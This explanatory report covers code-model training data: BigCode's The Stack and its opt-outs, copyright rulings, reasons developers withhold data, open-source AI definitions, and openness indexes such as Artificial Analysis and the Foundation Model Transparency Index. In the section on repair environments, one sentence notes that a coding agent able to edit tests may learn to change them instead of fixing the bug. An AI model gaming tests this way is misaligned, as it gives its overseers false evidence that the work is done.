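Copies of the old version remain on other people's disks. BigCode's terms for the first Stack require users to update their copies, but BigCode cannot enforce this. Models already trained on the code do not change either. Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from trained weights an open technical problem. They also acknowledge that an open licence lets others copy a project into their own repositories, and that these copies stay in the dataset when the original author opts out.

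Few people have used the opt-out procedure. Before BigCode trained StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. For StarCoder2, BigCode announced an opt-out deadline of 20 November 2023 on X and removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. This removed 22,066 files, or roughly one in 30,000.

The low number of opt-outs is weak evidence that most programmers consent, because most people whose code is in the dataset probably don't know it exists. BigCode found nobody who wanted to opt out in interviews and workshops with 50 people, but those who come to a workshop about data rights at a Mozilla festival already know about the dataset.

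### The complaint about unlicensed code

In the *Legal issue(s)* thread on StarCoder's discussion page, arborelia accused the project of illegally building The Stack v2 on copyrighted code with no licence. Arborelia had asked for their own repositories to be removed. The lookup page showed that version 2.1 no longer contained them, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which BigCode had used to train StarCoder2. Arborelia added that copyright is not an "opt-out" system.

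The post begins by naming the wrong model. StarCoder was trained on version 1.2 of the first dataset, which was limited to permissive licences. The post is right about StarCoder2, since Lozhkov and colleagues describe the inclusion of unlicensed files as the main difference between the two datasets. It is also right that a request made after November 2023 could not affect training, given their deadline. Arborelia does not give the date of their request, so it is unclear whether BigCode missed it or received it too late.

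Publishing code on GitHub without a licence lets other users view and fork it there, but generally gives them no right to reuse it elsewhere. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* makes the same point about version 3. Whether the project could legally use such code would then depend on an exception to copyright, such as fair use in the United States.

Even if BigCode's rule is legal, it is odd that it excluded code under the GPL, which gives everyone permission to copy, but included code whose authors gave no permission at all. BigCode explains that it was unsure how the copyleft community felt about training and that there was relatively little copyleft code. Both reasons make sense, but neither shows that authors who chose no licence felt any better about training.

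Arborelia also complained that the dataset does not correctly attribute code whose licences require attribution. In BigCode's own account, Hughes and colleagues write that the project kept only licences without an attribution clause, but they also tell users to follow attribution clauses where they apply. The MIT licence, the most common of the permissive licences, has such a clause.

BigCode did not reply in the thread. The closest thing to an answer is in Hugging Face's description of version 3, which makes users responsible for following the original licences. Version 3 records each file's source to help them do this. It still includes unlicensed files, so the complaint did not change the policy.

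### What the courts have decided

The main lawsuit over training code is *Doe v. GitHub*, which anonymous programmers filed in 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They had published code under open-source licences and objected that Copilot and Codex could reproduce it without the author's name or licence.

The programmers' central claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information" such as an author's name or licence terms. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so the total could have been very large given how much code Copilot produces. The district court dismissed the claim because the programmers had not shown Copilot producing an identical copy of any work, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*.

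On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. In its opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue. But it found that, by the programmers' own account, the tools create new works that never contained the missing information, and that leaving information out of a new work does not count as removing it.

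Groups that had supported the defendants welcomed the ruling. Mullin (2026) did so for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, and CCIA, a technology trade group, wrote in the headline of *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the court "saves AI Training". CCIA's headline overstates the ruling. The court did not decide whether training on code is fair use, because the programmers' remaining claims did not include ordinary copyright infringement. It also refused to consider their argument about how the companies had handled code before training, because they had not raised it properly. CCIA concedes that close similarity between two works can still be evidence that someone removed the information.

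Two breach-of-contract claims were not part of the appeal. They may matter more to open-source authors, since a licence is of little use to them if a company can train on the code and ignore the conditions.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, another appeals court ruled directly on fair use. The Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

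The ruling against Ross is a poor guide to code models. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls Ross a former rival of Thomson Reuters in legal research, whereas a code model does not usually compete with a particular programmer's library. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, but Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies it had downloaded. That payment was over how the company had acquired the data, which a published dataset would reveal.

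### Why most developers withhold their data

A cautious lawyer would advise most companies to say nothing about their training data. Publishing a dataset creates new copies for the public, which a court might not accept even if it accepts copying for training. It also lets possible plaintiffs see whose work the company used. A developer can avoid the first problem by distributing only a list of Software Heritage identifiers, but this makes the second problem worse. Outsiders have little reason to respect the second concern, since it amounts to saying that authors might enforce their rights if they knew their work had been used.

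Competition is a better reason to withhold training data, though it applies more to some parts of the data than others. Any rival can download public repositories, so a list of them saves little more than the months a crawl takes. The filtering, the proportions of different sources and any specially written material are worth more. BigCode published nearly all of this for StarCoder2, and Nvidia and JetBrains have trained models on versions of The Stack. Such reuse is a success for a research project, but a company selling its own model would have paid for its competitors' data. Kocetkov and colleagues argue that the field moves faster when groups don't have to repeat the same work on data cleaning. They are probably right, but whoever publishes gives up a competitive advantage for a benefit that the whole field shares. A developer could keep more of that advantage by publishing a year late.

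Code datasets can also expose personal data. Programmers accidentally publish passwords and access keys, and a dataset makes these easier to find by gathering them in one place. Masking helps but misses some. Hughes and colleagues report an F1 score of 90% for their detection model, a measure that combines the share of secrets found with the share of detections that are correct. In a dataset with hundreds of millions of files, the number of missed secrets could be large. This risk justifies withholding the raw files, but not a lookup tool that lets people check whether their own passwords are included. Secrecy also offers less protection than it seems to, because a model can reproduce secrets from unpublished training data.

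Contracts can prevent model developers from publishing training data at all. In 2024, Stack Overflow made deals that give Google and OpenAI access to its questions and answers, and a buyer of such data can't normally pass it on. Companies also buy private code, or hire programmers to write examples, on confidential terms. But an agreement not to redistribute text rarely needs to keep the source secret, and Stack Overflow announced both deals itself.

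Most of these reasons for withholding training data are stronger arguments against releasing the files than against identifying them. Lozhkov and colleagues point out that when developers do neither, authors can't tell whether a model learned from their work, social scientists can't examine the data for bias, and other developers can't reuse it or check it for test questions. A list of file identifiers and a search page would solve much of this problem. Few companies offer even that, and the summary of training content that EU law requires is much less detailed.

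### Why the pre-training corpus is no longer enough

Even a complete list of pre-training files would explain only part of a current code model. If Moonshot published its whole pre-training corpus, readers would learn almost nothing about why Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than K3, because the difference comes mostly from post-training.

Post-training data is harder to publish well because much of it comes from other models. StarCoder2's pre-training already relied on another model to a small extent. BigCode used Meta's Llama 2 to rate 20,000 Stack Overflow question-and-answer pairs, trained a small classifier on the ratings and used it to filter the rest. Repeating this requires the version of Llama, the prompt, the ratings and the cut-off score, none of which are in the finished list of questions.

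Olmo 3, a fully open family of general-purpose models that the non-profit Ai2 released in November 2025, shows how much more there is to publish now. Ai2 released separate datasets for each stage of post-training:

- For supervised fine-tuning, it published worked examples with long chains of reasoning, many of them written by other models.
- For preference training, it published pairs of answers. It took the better answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a version with 0.6 billion, and trained Olmo to favour the first.
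- For reinforcement learning, it published problems together with the means of checking an answer. For programming problems, these are test cases.

Anyone can read these datasets and train on them, but Alibaba has not published the data behind Qwen3, so nobody can trace the preferred answers to their original sources. If Qwen3 memorised a GPL-licensed function and repeated it in an answer, Olmo may have learned it too, and searching Ai2's pre-training data would not find the original. The same problem is spreading to pre-training. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that a 2025 crawl of GitHub includes a substantial amount of code that AI models wrote or helped to write.

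Agents that repair whole projects practise in environments, which contain more than a problem and its test cases. An environment for fixing a bug includes the project as it stood before the repair, the right version of every package it depends on, a description of the bug and the tests that decide whether the repair worked. It also includes rules, such as how long the agent has and whether it can use the internet. These rules affect what the model learns. An agent that can edit the tests, for example, may learn to do that instead of fixing the bug. Publishing only the bug descriptions would leave out the tests needed to check a repair.

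Hugging Face built The Stack v3 from one snapshot of each repository, without its history, so the dataset doesn't show what a project looked like before and after a repair. It also leaves out pull requests, which StarCoder2's training set had included. A developer who builds environments from public projects has to collect that history separately. If the developer then publishes the environments, it distributes entire projects and faces the same licensing problems as BigCode.

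Outsiders have begun to publish recordings of other companies' models carrying out tasks. A list on Hugging Face includes a set of about 4,000 coding and debugging traces named after Kimi K3 and one of about 12,500 named after Anthropic's Fable 5. Such sets are useful for training, but besides the model's name, a user would need to know which tasks the model received, which software ran it, and whether anyone discarded the failures. The big American providers' terms generally forbid using their models' output to build competing models, which gives a developer that did so another reason not to publish its post-training data.

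## When a code model counts as open source

Neither StarCoder2 nor Qwen3.8-27B meets the best-known definition of open source AI, although people call both models "open source". BigCode identified the files it used to train StarCoder2 but restricts what people may do with the model. Alibaba seems to let anyone use Qwen3.8-27B for any purpose but not to disclose its training data.

### The Open Source AI Definition

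The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition protects four freedoms from the free-software movement: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes.

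Permission alone doesn't make a system possible to modify. A programmer who may legally change a program still can't do much with the machine code alone. The software definition therefore requires source code in the "preferred form" for making changes, and the initiative had to decide what that form is for a machine-learning system. It settled on three things:

- The parameters, which include the weights, under terms that the initiative approves.
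- The complete source code for training and running the system, including the programs that filtered the data and the settings of the training run, under approved licences.
- "Data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

To meet the data information requirement, developers must describe all their training data, including any they can't share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the data that others can get for free or buy, and say where to get it.

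The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Anyone may copy and pass on "open" data, such as a repository under the MIT licence, and the developer must share it. Anyone may inspect "public" data, such as a GitHub repository without a licence, but not necessarily redistribute it. "Obtainable" data includes anything on sale. For public and obtainable data, the developer only has to give full details of where to find it. For "unshareable" data, such as a company's private code, a detailed description is enough. The answers are slightly stricter than the definition, which requires only a list even for open data.

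The initiative does not certify models, but volunteers tested drafts of the definition on existing ones. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both.

### Mozilla's count and the older definition

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none ships the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's AI definition requires. Next to this finding, Mozilla lists ten points under the name "The OSI definition", but they are the initiative's older definition for software. They cover matters such as free redistribution and access to source code and don't mention training data, so a reader who checks the sixteen models against the list will not find the condition they failed.

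The field is also larger than sixteen well-known releases. In the same report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss consortium for publishing a model's weights, data and training code.

The older definition is still useful for judging licences. Its fifth and sixth points forbid discrimination against people or groups and against fields of endeavour, which rules out OpenRAIL's list of forbidden uses. But a model needs more than an approved licence to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative reports in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have approved licences, but warns that this does not mean they meet the AI definition.

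### The Model Openness Framework

In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) proposed a more detailed test, which the Linux Foundation's AI group now maintains. They distinguish completeness, which is how many parts a developer releases, from openness, which is whether each part has a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The framework groups 17 components, two of them optional, into three classes. Each class includes everything in the class above it in this table.

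| Class | Required components it adds | What they let a user do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use the model, fine-tune it, build a product |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, supporting libraries | Understand the training, check benchmark claims |
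| I, Open Science | Research paper, datasets, data-processing code, weights from intermediate stages | Audit the data, reproduce a similar model |

The model card and data card are short documents that summarise the model and its training data. The last column follows *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation of the online tool that applies the framework.

A component with a restrictive licence counts as missing. If that component is the weights, the model gets no class, however much else the developer has published. White and colleagues make an exception for datasets, which may have any licence or none. This exception suits code, because a project like BigCode can't put a new licence on millions of other people's files.

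The Open Source AI Definition falls between Classes II and I of the framework. It requires the data-processing code, which only Class I requires, and much more information about the data than a typical data card contains. It doesn't require the datasets or the intermediate weights. Developers assign their own class with the online tool, so a badge is a developer's claim about its own model, which other people can dispute.

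### The dispute over data

Critics wanted the initiative to require the data itself. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the public cannot reproduce a system under these rules. He blames this on the initiative's reluctance to publish a definition that no existing system could meet. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows secret data "makes no sense". The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the original four freedoms, also wants training data to be free, but FOSS Force reports that the foundation accepts there may be valid moral reasons for some exceptions.

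The most demanding proposal, Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), is specifically about code models. It describes an ideal assistant whose training data is all identified, public and under free licences, and which people would use only to write free software. A licence that enforced this last condition would violate the freedom to use a system for any purpose, but the committee behind the statement presents it as an ideal rather than a definition.

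The initiative replies that training data is not source code, since even a model's own developer struggles to rebuild the model from it. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for the initiative judged that the training and data-processing code matters more than the data for modifying a model. The initiative adds that laws that allow training on data often limit resharing it, and that works in the public domain in one country may not be in another. A strict rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Mozilla endorsed the definition partly because it avoids disqualifying many otherwise open projects.

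Suppose a software company wants a code model that has never learned from a particular GPL-licensed library, because it worries that the model will copy the library into its products. (Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, has a similar example, of a developer who wants to remove all Reddit data before training.)

Weights are a good starting point for many modifications to a code model, such as making it better at Java. A company that has only the weights can also train the model to avoid a particular library's function names, or block outputs that resemble the library. But it can't tell how much the model learned from the library, or dependably remove that knowledge.

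With data information as well, the company could find the library on the developer's list, leave it out and train a new model with the published code. It would also have to download the other files, because the list wouldn't show edited copies of the library in other projects. For unshareable data, the company would have only a description, which probably doesn't mention individual libraries. The initiative suggests that users can leave out the unshareable data and retrain on the rest. That would solve the company's problem, but the new model might be much worse.

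Even if the company had all the training data, it would still have to pay to retrain the model. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, StarCoder's 320,000 hours would cost $640,000, and StarCoder was small by current standards. Hardly anyone will spend that to remove one library, so the defenders are right that people seldom modify a model by changing its training data.

But the company might only want to know whether the library was in the data. Searching for it takes little work and no training, but requires the files or an exact list. The freedom to study a model is therefore a stronger reason to require data than the freedom to modify it. The initiative agrees that training data is important for study, yet most of its argument is about the preferred form for modification.

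The argument that a strict rule would exclude nearly every useful model is weaker than it looks, because the lenient rule excludes nearly all of them too. In May 2026 the G7 countries' digital ministers approved a set of labels for AI models that the initiative had helped to write:

- "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the weights, training code, code to run the model and full training data, all under an open-source licence.
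- "Open Source AI" is the same, except that a developer may replace data with data information where sharing is "legally or technically impossible".
- "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence.
- "Weights Available AI" is for the same parts under a licence that restricts use.

The analyst firm RedMonk applied these labels to its own sample of prominent models in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, and found that 28 were closed, 20 were Open Weights and 20 were Weights Available. None reached either open-source tier. RedMonk did not include OLMo and Pythia, which it considered uncompetitive, but both publish their data and would not need the exception. Few models, if any, have therefore qualified as open source only because of the exception.

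The exception makes most sense in fields like medicine, where patients' privacy comes first. Developers of code models need it less because much of their training data is already on public websites. It matters mainly for private code, where the G7's wording is stricter than the initiative's. A developer that only wants to keep its data from competitors would not qualify, but one that had signed a confidentiality agreement might, even though it chose to sign.

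### Three models, three results

StarCoder2 fails the Open Source AI Definition on one condition, its licence. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ says the model "would probably pass" under different terms, and its *2024 end-of-year review* drops the "probably". According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the Free Software Foundation has also declared such licences nonfree. StarCoder2 does worse under the Model Openness Framework, where it doesn't even reach Class III, although BigCode published far more than that class requires.

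Qwen3.8-27B meets the condition on parameters because it has an Apache 2.0 licence, but it fails the other two because it lacks data information and the full training code. Alibaba did not publish the data behind Qwen3, and there is no sign that it has treated this model differently. The model could reach Class III if Alibaba also published the required documents under open licences.

Olmo 3 meets the definition. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter with a writer who works at Ai2, Ai2 released all the data, code, weights, logs and methods. The weights have an Apache 2.0 licence. The initiative's volunteers tested an earlier OLMo, but Ai2 has not become more secretive since. The post-training data generated by Qwen3 models is the uncertain part, because the definition doesn't specify how far back a description of the data's origins must go. Olmo 3 would still fall short of the Conservancy's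 ideal, because much of the web text in its training data has no free licence.

| | StarCoder2 | Qwen3.8-27B | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights free for any use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full training code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training data published or identified | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open Source AI Definition | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Model Openness Framework | No class | Class III at most | Class I |
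| G7 label | Weights Available | Open Weights | Open Source |

StarCoder2 and Qwen3.8-27B both fail the definition, but BigCode could make StarCoder2 meet it by changing the licence, while Alibaba would have to disclose how it built Qwen3.8-27B. The company that wants to remove a library could start from StarCoder2 or Olmo 3, but not from Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B still ranks above StarCoder2 under the G7 labels, because the labels below the open-source tiers depend only on the licence.

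### Open-washing

Open-washing is describing a model as open, or open source, when its developer withholds important parts or restricts its use. Meta's Llama is the usual example. The European Open Source AI Index says Meta aggressively markets Llama as "open source" although very little besides the weights is open. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a milder case. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) does not count it as open source, despite its modified MIT licence.

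The "open source" label is valuable because open-source software earned it a good reputation over decades. Marcus complains that companies that release only weights get nearly all the good press without giving outsiders the means to investigate or rebuild the model. Programmers may also adopt an "open source" model without asking a lawyer, since they know what the term means for software. Osborne (2025), in *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, points to a possible legal benefit, the exemptions in the EU's AI Act for models under a free and open-source licence. A developer that releases only weights also keeps its training data away from competitors and possible plaintiffs.

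Some mislabelling is accidental. Marcus wrote his article after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, correctly called a new model open-weight but *The New York Times* called it open-source. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University studied about 20,000 models found by searching Hugging Face for "open" or "open source". Nearly 60% had no licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, so users can't tell how they are allowed to use those models. White and colleagues describe a more dangerous mistake, in which people fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and publish the result under Apache 2.0. A company that trusts the new licence could breach the original terms without knowing they exist.

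A new licence could add to the confusion. On 13 August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the initiative to approve OpenMDW 1.1 (Dolan, 2026, *For Approval*). In one document, the licence covers whatever software, data and weights a developer publishes, but it doesn't require them to publish any particular part. If the initiative approves it, a developer could release weights alone under an approved licence written for AI models, and the result would still not be open-source AI. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* also notes a clause that ends a user's rights if they sue over patents or copyright in the model materials. A programmer who sued because a model had trained on their code could therefore lose permission to use the model.

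Nobody can do much to stop open-washing. Kühn points out that the initiative never secured a trademark on "open source", so it can't prevent a company from using the term. The G7 document is not binding. Under it, anyone who calls a model "open" should state which components are available and with what restrictions, which would at least let a programmer see when "open" meant only the weights.

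## How openness indexes score a model

A model either meets a definition of openness or doesn't, so a definition can't show which of two failing models is more open. Indexes are meant to show this with a score or a rank. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, scores individual models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on how much they disclose. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands rates models whose developers call them open.

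### Artificial Analysis: points out of 18

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its Openness Index on 1 December 2025. A model can earn up to 6 points for availability, which is whether people can get it and use it freely, and up to 12 for transparency, which is whether they could rebuild it or reuse its data and methods. The company relies on what developers have published about their own models. The *Openness Index Methodology* lists six components, and for each the company picks the description that best fits the model.

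| Component | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | Closed, no API | Closed, API hides some output | Closed, API shows all output | Downloadable |
| Weights: licence | Closed, or no commercial use | Commercial use with attribution | Commercial use without attribution | No meaningful limits |
| Data: access | Little or nothing disclosed | Some sources and categories described | Full mix described, substantial part shared | All data shared |
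| Data: licence | No commercial use, or no substantial data shared | Commercial use with attribution | Commercial use without attribution | No meaningful limits |
| Method: disclosure | Little or nothing | Architecture | Some technical details | Full technical details |
| Method: code | None | Frameworks named and openly available | Complete training code or guide | The same, with commercial use allowed |

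The company scores the data rows separately for pre-training and post-training and averages the two. The formula is

score = 100 × (weights access + weights licence + average data access + average data licence + method disclosure + method code) / 18.

Olmo 3 gets 3 + 3 points for its weights, 3 + 1 for its data and 3 + 3 for its method. That makes 6 points for availability and 10 for transparency, a total of 16 out of 18, or about 89%. It loses two points because its data licence requires attribution.

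No model had full marks at launch or a year later. On 5 December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 14 entries tied for the top score of 89, from three developers: Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models. All 14 lost the same two points. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was next with 83.

Closed models score at the bottom. In a draft specification with examples, Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-5.1 only one point for access, because its API hides the model's reasoning, and none for its licence. GPT-5 gets zero for data and method. If GPT-5.1 also does, its total is 1 of 18 points, or 6 out of 100, the same as o3 and GPT-5 nano on the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets two points for access because its API shows all the output, so it would score 11 if it got zero in every other category.

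Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 3 points for its downloadable weights but only 1 for its licence, because of the clause about displaying the model's name. The specification doesn't give its other scores. Because Moonshot hasn't released its data or complete training code, it could earn at most 1 point for data access, none for the data licence, 3 for describing its method and 1 for naming its frameworks. Kimi K2's total must therefore be between 4 and 9 points, or between 22 and 50 out of 100.

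The licence scale treats Kimi K2 oddly. K2 loses two of the three points for a display clause that applies only to very large businesses, while a licence that requires no attribution but has other restrictions gets 2 points. Kimi K3's licence is clearly tighter, with an extra condition for hosting companies, but K3 would presumably also get 1 point, since the next level down is for licences that forbid commercial use altogether.

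An updated model can also score lower than its predecessor, because Artificial Analysis counts only what a developer says explicitly about the new release, unless the developer states which parts haven't changed. This may explain why Zhipu's GLM-4.5 has 3 points for disclosing its method and GLM-4.6 has only 1. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training, could score below K3 simply because Moonshot didn't repeat what it had disclosed about K3.

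### StarCoder2 on the same scale

StarCoder2 is a good test of the scale because it fits some of the descriptions badly.

Most of the model is easy to score. The weights can be downloaded, which earns 3 points. The licence allows commercial use and doesn't require a credit in the product, but it forbids certain uses, so it fits the 2-point description. BigCode published a detailed paper and the training code, which should earn all 6 points for method. That makes 11 points before scoring the data.

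The specification labels the top level for pre-training data "Full data shared", but its detailed text requires full disclosure of the data needed to produce the final model. BigCode's list of identifiers discloses exactly which source files BigCode used, but does not share the files. The list omits the pull requests, documentation and other text, though the paper describes these. A lenient scorer would give 3 points for access and 1 for the licence.

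A strict scorer would want the files. The next level down requires more than a trillion tokens of shared pre-training data, and the largest StarCoder2 training set has only 913 billion unique tokens, so BigCode would miss that level even if it had shared every file. The strict score is therefore 1 for access and 0 for the licence.

Artificial Analysis seems to judge the licence of training data on the collection, not on each document. Olmo 3 gets 1 point for the licence although much of its web text has no free licence. Artificial Analysis says the most restrictive licence decides the score, so the unlicensed files in The Stack v2 could justify a zero even from a lenient scorer if each file were judged separately.

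StarCoder2's base model also has no post-training stage, and the published rules don't cover how to average the pre-training and post-training scores when one is missing. A scorer could use the pre-training score alone or enter zero for post-training.

| | Leave post-training out | Count post-training as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers count as full disclosure | 15/18, or 83 | 13/18, or 72 |
| Only shared files count | 12/18, or 67 | 11.5/18, or 64 |

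Two careful people who agree on all the facts could score the same release anywhere from 64 to 83. The upper end is easier to defend, because BigCode can't withhold data that doesn't exist, and an exact list of files is worth much more than the partial description that normally earns 1 point.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from several other universities. The index scores a company on what it discloses about its flagship foundation model (a large general-purpose model). It has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each.

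Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, group the current indicators by stage:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, paid human labour, computing power and training code.
- 30 indicators cover the model itself, including its architecture, access to it, and tests of its capabilities and risks.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model, what the developer forbids and how it handles reports of misuse.

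The team contacted 23 companies for this edition and scored 13. Seven wrote their own reports. The team wrote the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent built on Claude 4. On average, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on 8. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

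#### StarCoder's 85

StarCoder scored 85 in the May 2024 edition, the highest score that year. Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024) lists the answers that the score was based on. BigCode earned points for giving the size and sources of its data, recording each repository's licence, letting anyone download the training set, and reporting what it paid the 1,399 people who labelled personal data in code samples.

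The form has some strange entries. It gives the time needed to build the model as 11,208 hours, or 467 days, but 320,000 processor-hours on 512 processors comes to about 26 days. The figure may be processor-hours for one part of the training, but BigCode still got the point. An answer about volunteer annotators includes the words "I assume", so whoever filled it in wasn't sure. Several indicators have a score of 1 next to the justification "Not disclosed", which is probably left over from a draft. These entries don't make StarCoder less open than its score suggests, but they show that a point can be given for an answer that may not have been checked.

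#### The December 2025 results

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. The mean was 40.69. The paper's abstract gives it as 40, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives it as 41. No newer edition has appeared, so the latest scores are for models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

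The mean had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress on transparency has deteriorated. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team deliberately made some of the others stricter, for example by no longer giving a point for saying that a language model can generate text. The set of companies also changed. The four that the team scored for the first time averaged 21.5, and without them the mean would have been about 49. The team also left out BigCode, which had scored 85, because it excludes developers that aren't companies.

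AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged about 50, compared with about 35 for the eight with closed ones. IBM accounts for most of this lead. Without it, the open-weight average would be about 39. The median open-weight developer, DeepSeek, scored 32, below the closed median of 37. Wan and colleagues similarly separate IBM and AI21 Labs from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which released their weights but disclosed little else.

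Training data remained the weakest area. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five indicators for properties of the data, such as its size and whether outsiders can obtain it. Only IBM released code that lets others train and run its model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which matters most to someone comparing coding scores.

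### The European Open Source AI Index

Two academics at Radboud University founded the European Open Source AI Index, which a small team maintains with help from volunteers. It has 14 dimensions in three groups:

- Availability covers the data and weights of the base model, the data and weights of the version people use, and the training code.
- Documentation covers the code, the hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet, which is a standard description of a dataset.
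- Access covers an installable package, an API and the licences.

A contributor rates each dimension as open, partial or closed and adds a link to the evidence. Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, a copy of the project's instructions, explains the ratings. For example, training data is open if people can inspect or download all the sources, and partial if they can do so for some. The index covers only models that their developers describe or market as open, and it generally gives each model family one entry, based on the largest model.

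Code models have their own category. The entries show the evidence for three of them:

| | StarCoder2-15B-Instruct | SantaCoder | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model data | Sources described in a paper | Filtered from The Stack v1.1 | Proprietary |
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Training code | Available | Available | None |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Yes | Yes | None found |
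| Datasheet | None found | Available | None found |
| API | None found | Through Hugging Face | None found |
| Approved open-source licence for the model | No | No | No |

Contributors to the European Open Source AI Index rated the post-trained version of StarCoder2, not the base model, so there is no missing stage to account for. According to the index's *SantaCoder* entry, that small BigCode model from 2022 has a datasheet and an API. StarCoder2 has neither, although it is newer and far more capable. According to the index's *DeepSeek-Coder* entry, DeepSeek's code repository contains no training code. Someone who saw only that the repository existed could easily have given DeepSeek credit for releasing it.

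A fourth entry, CodeUp, is a version of Llama 3 that a PhD student trained further for programming. A public copy of the European Open Source AI Index's *CodeUp.yaml* lists one dimension as open, nine as partial and four as closed. With one point for open and half a point for partial, CodeUp would get 5.5 out of 14, or 39%. The datasets for the extra training are all public on Hugging Face, but Meta had not published the training data for Llama 3, and developers who build on the model cannot publish it themselves.

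Two of CodeUp's ratings rest on doubtful evidence. The hardware link leads to Meta's page on Llama 2, and the model card link leads to the card for Code Llama, but CodeUp is based on neither model. The published links let readers find such mistakes, and anyone can propose a correction.

On 27 August 2026, the index's list of mainly text models had 123 entries, with YuLan-Mini first, Apertus second and Olmo fourth. Crystal, from the research group LLM360, ranked 111th, although it had passed the volunteers' test of the Open Source AI Definition under the name CrystalCoder. Its low rank is probably due to an incomplete entry rather than to LLM360 becoming less open.

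### Why OpenAI is both last and joint third

The trackers largely agree about fully open models. Apertus and Olmo are near the top of both indexes that include them. Apertus also came first in *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark that scores 39 models on 21 transparency questions, based on the EU's AI Act. The trackers agree much less about other developers, such as OpenAI.

| Tracker | What it scored | Result |
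|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | o3 | 6 out of 100, joint last |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | OpenAI, with o3 as its flagship | 35 out of 100, 7th of 13 |
| European Open Source AI Index | gpt-oss | 61st of 123 |
| *MÖVE* | gpt-oss | 31 out of 42, joint 3rd of 39 |

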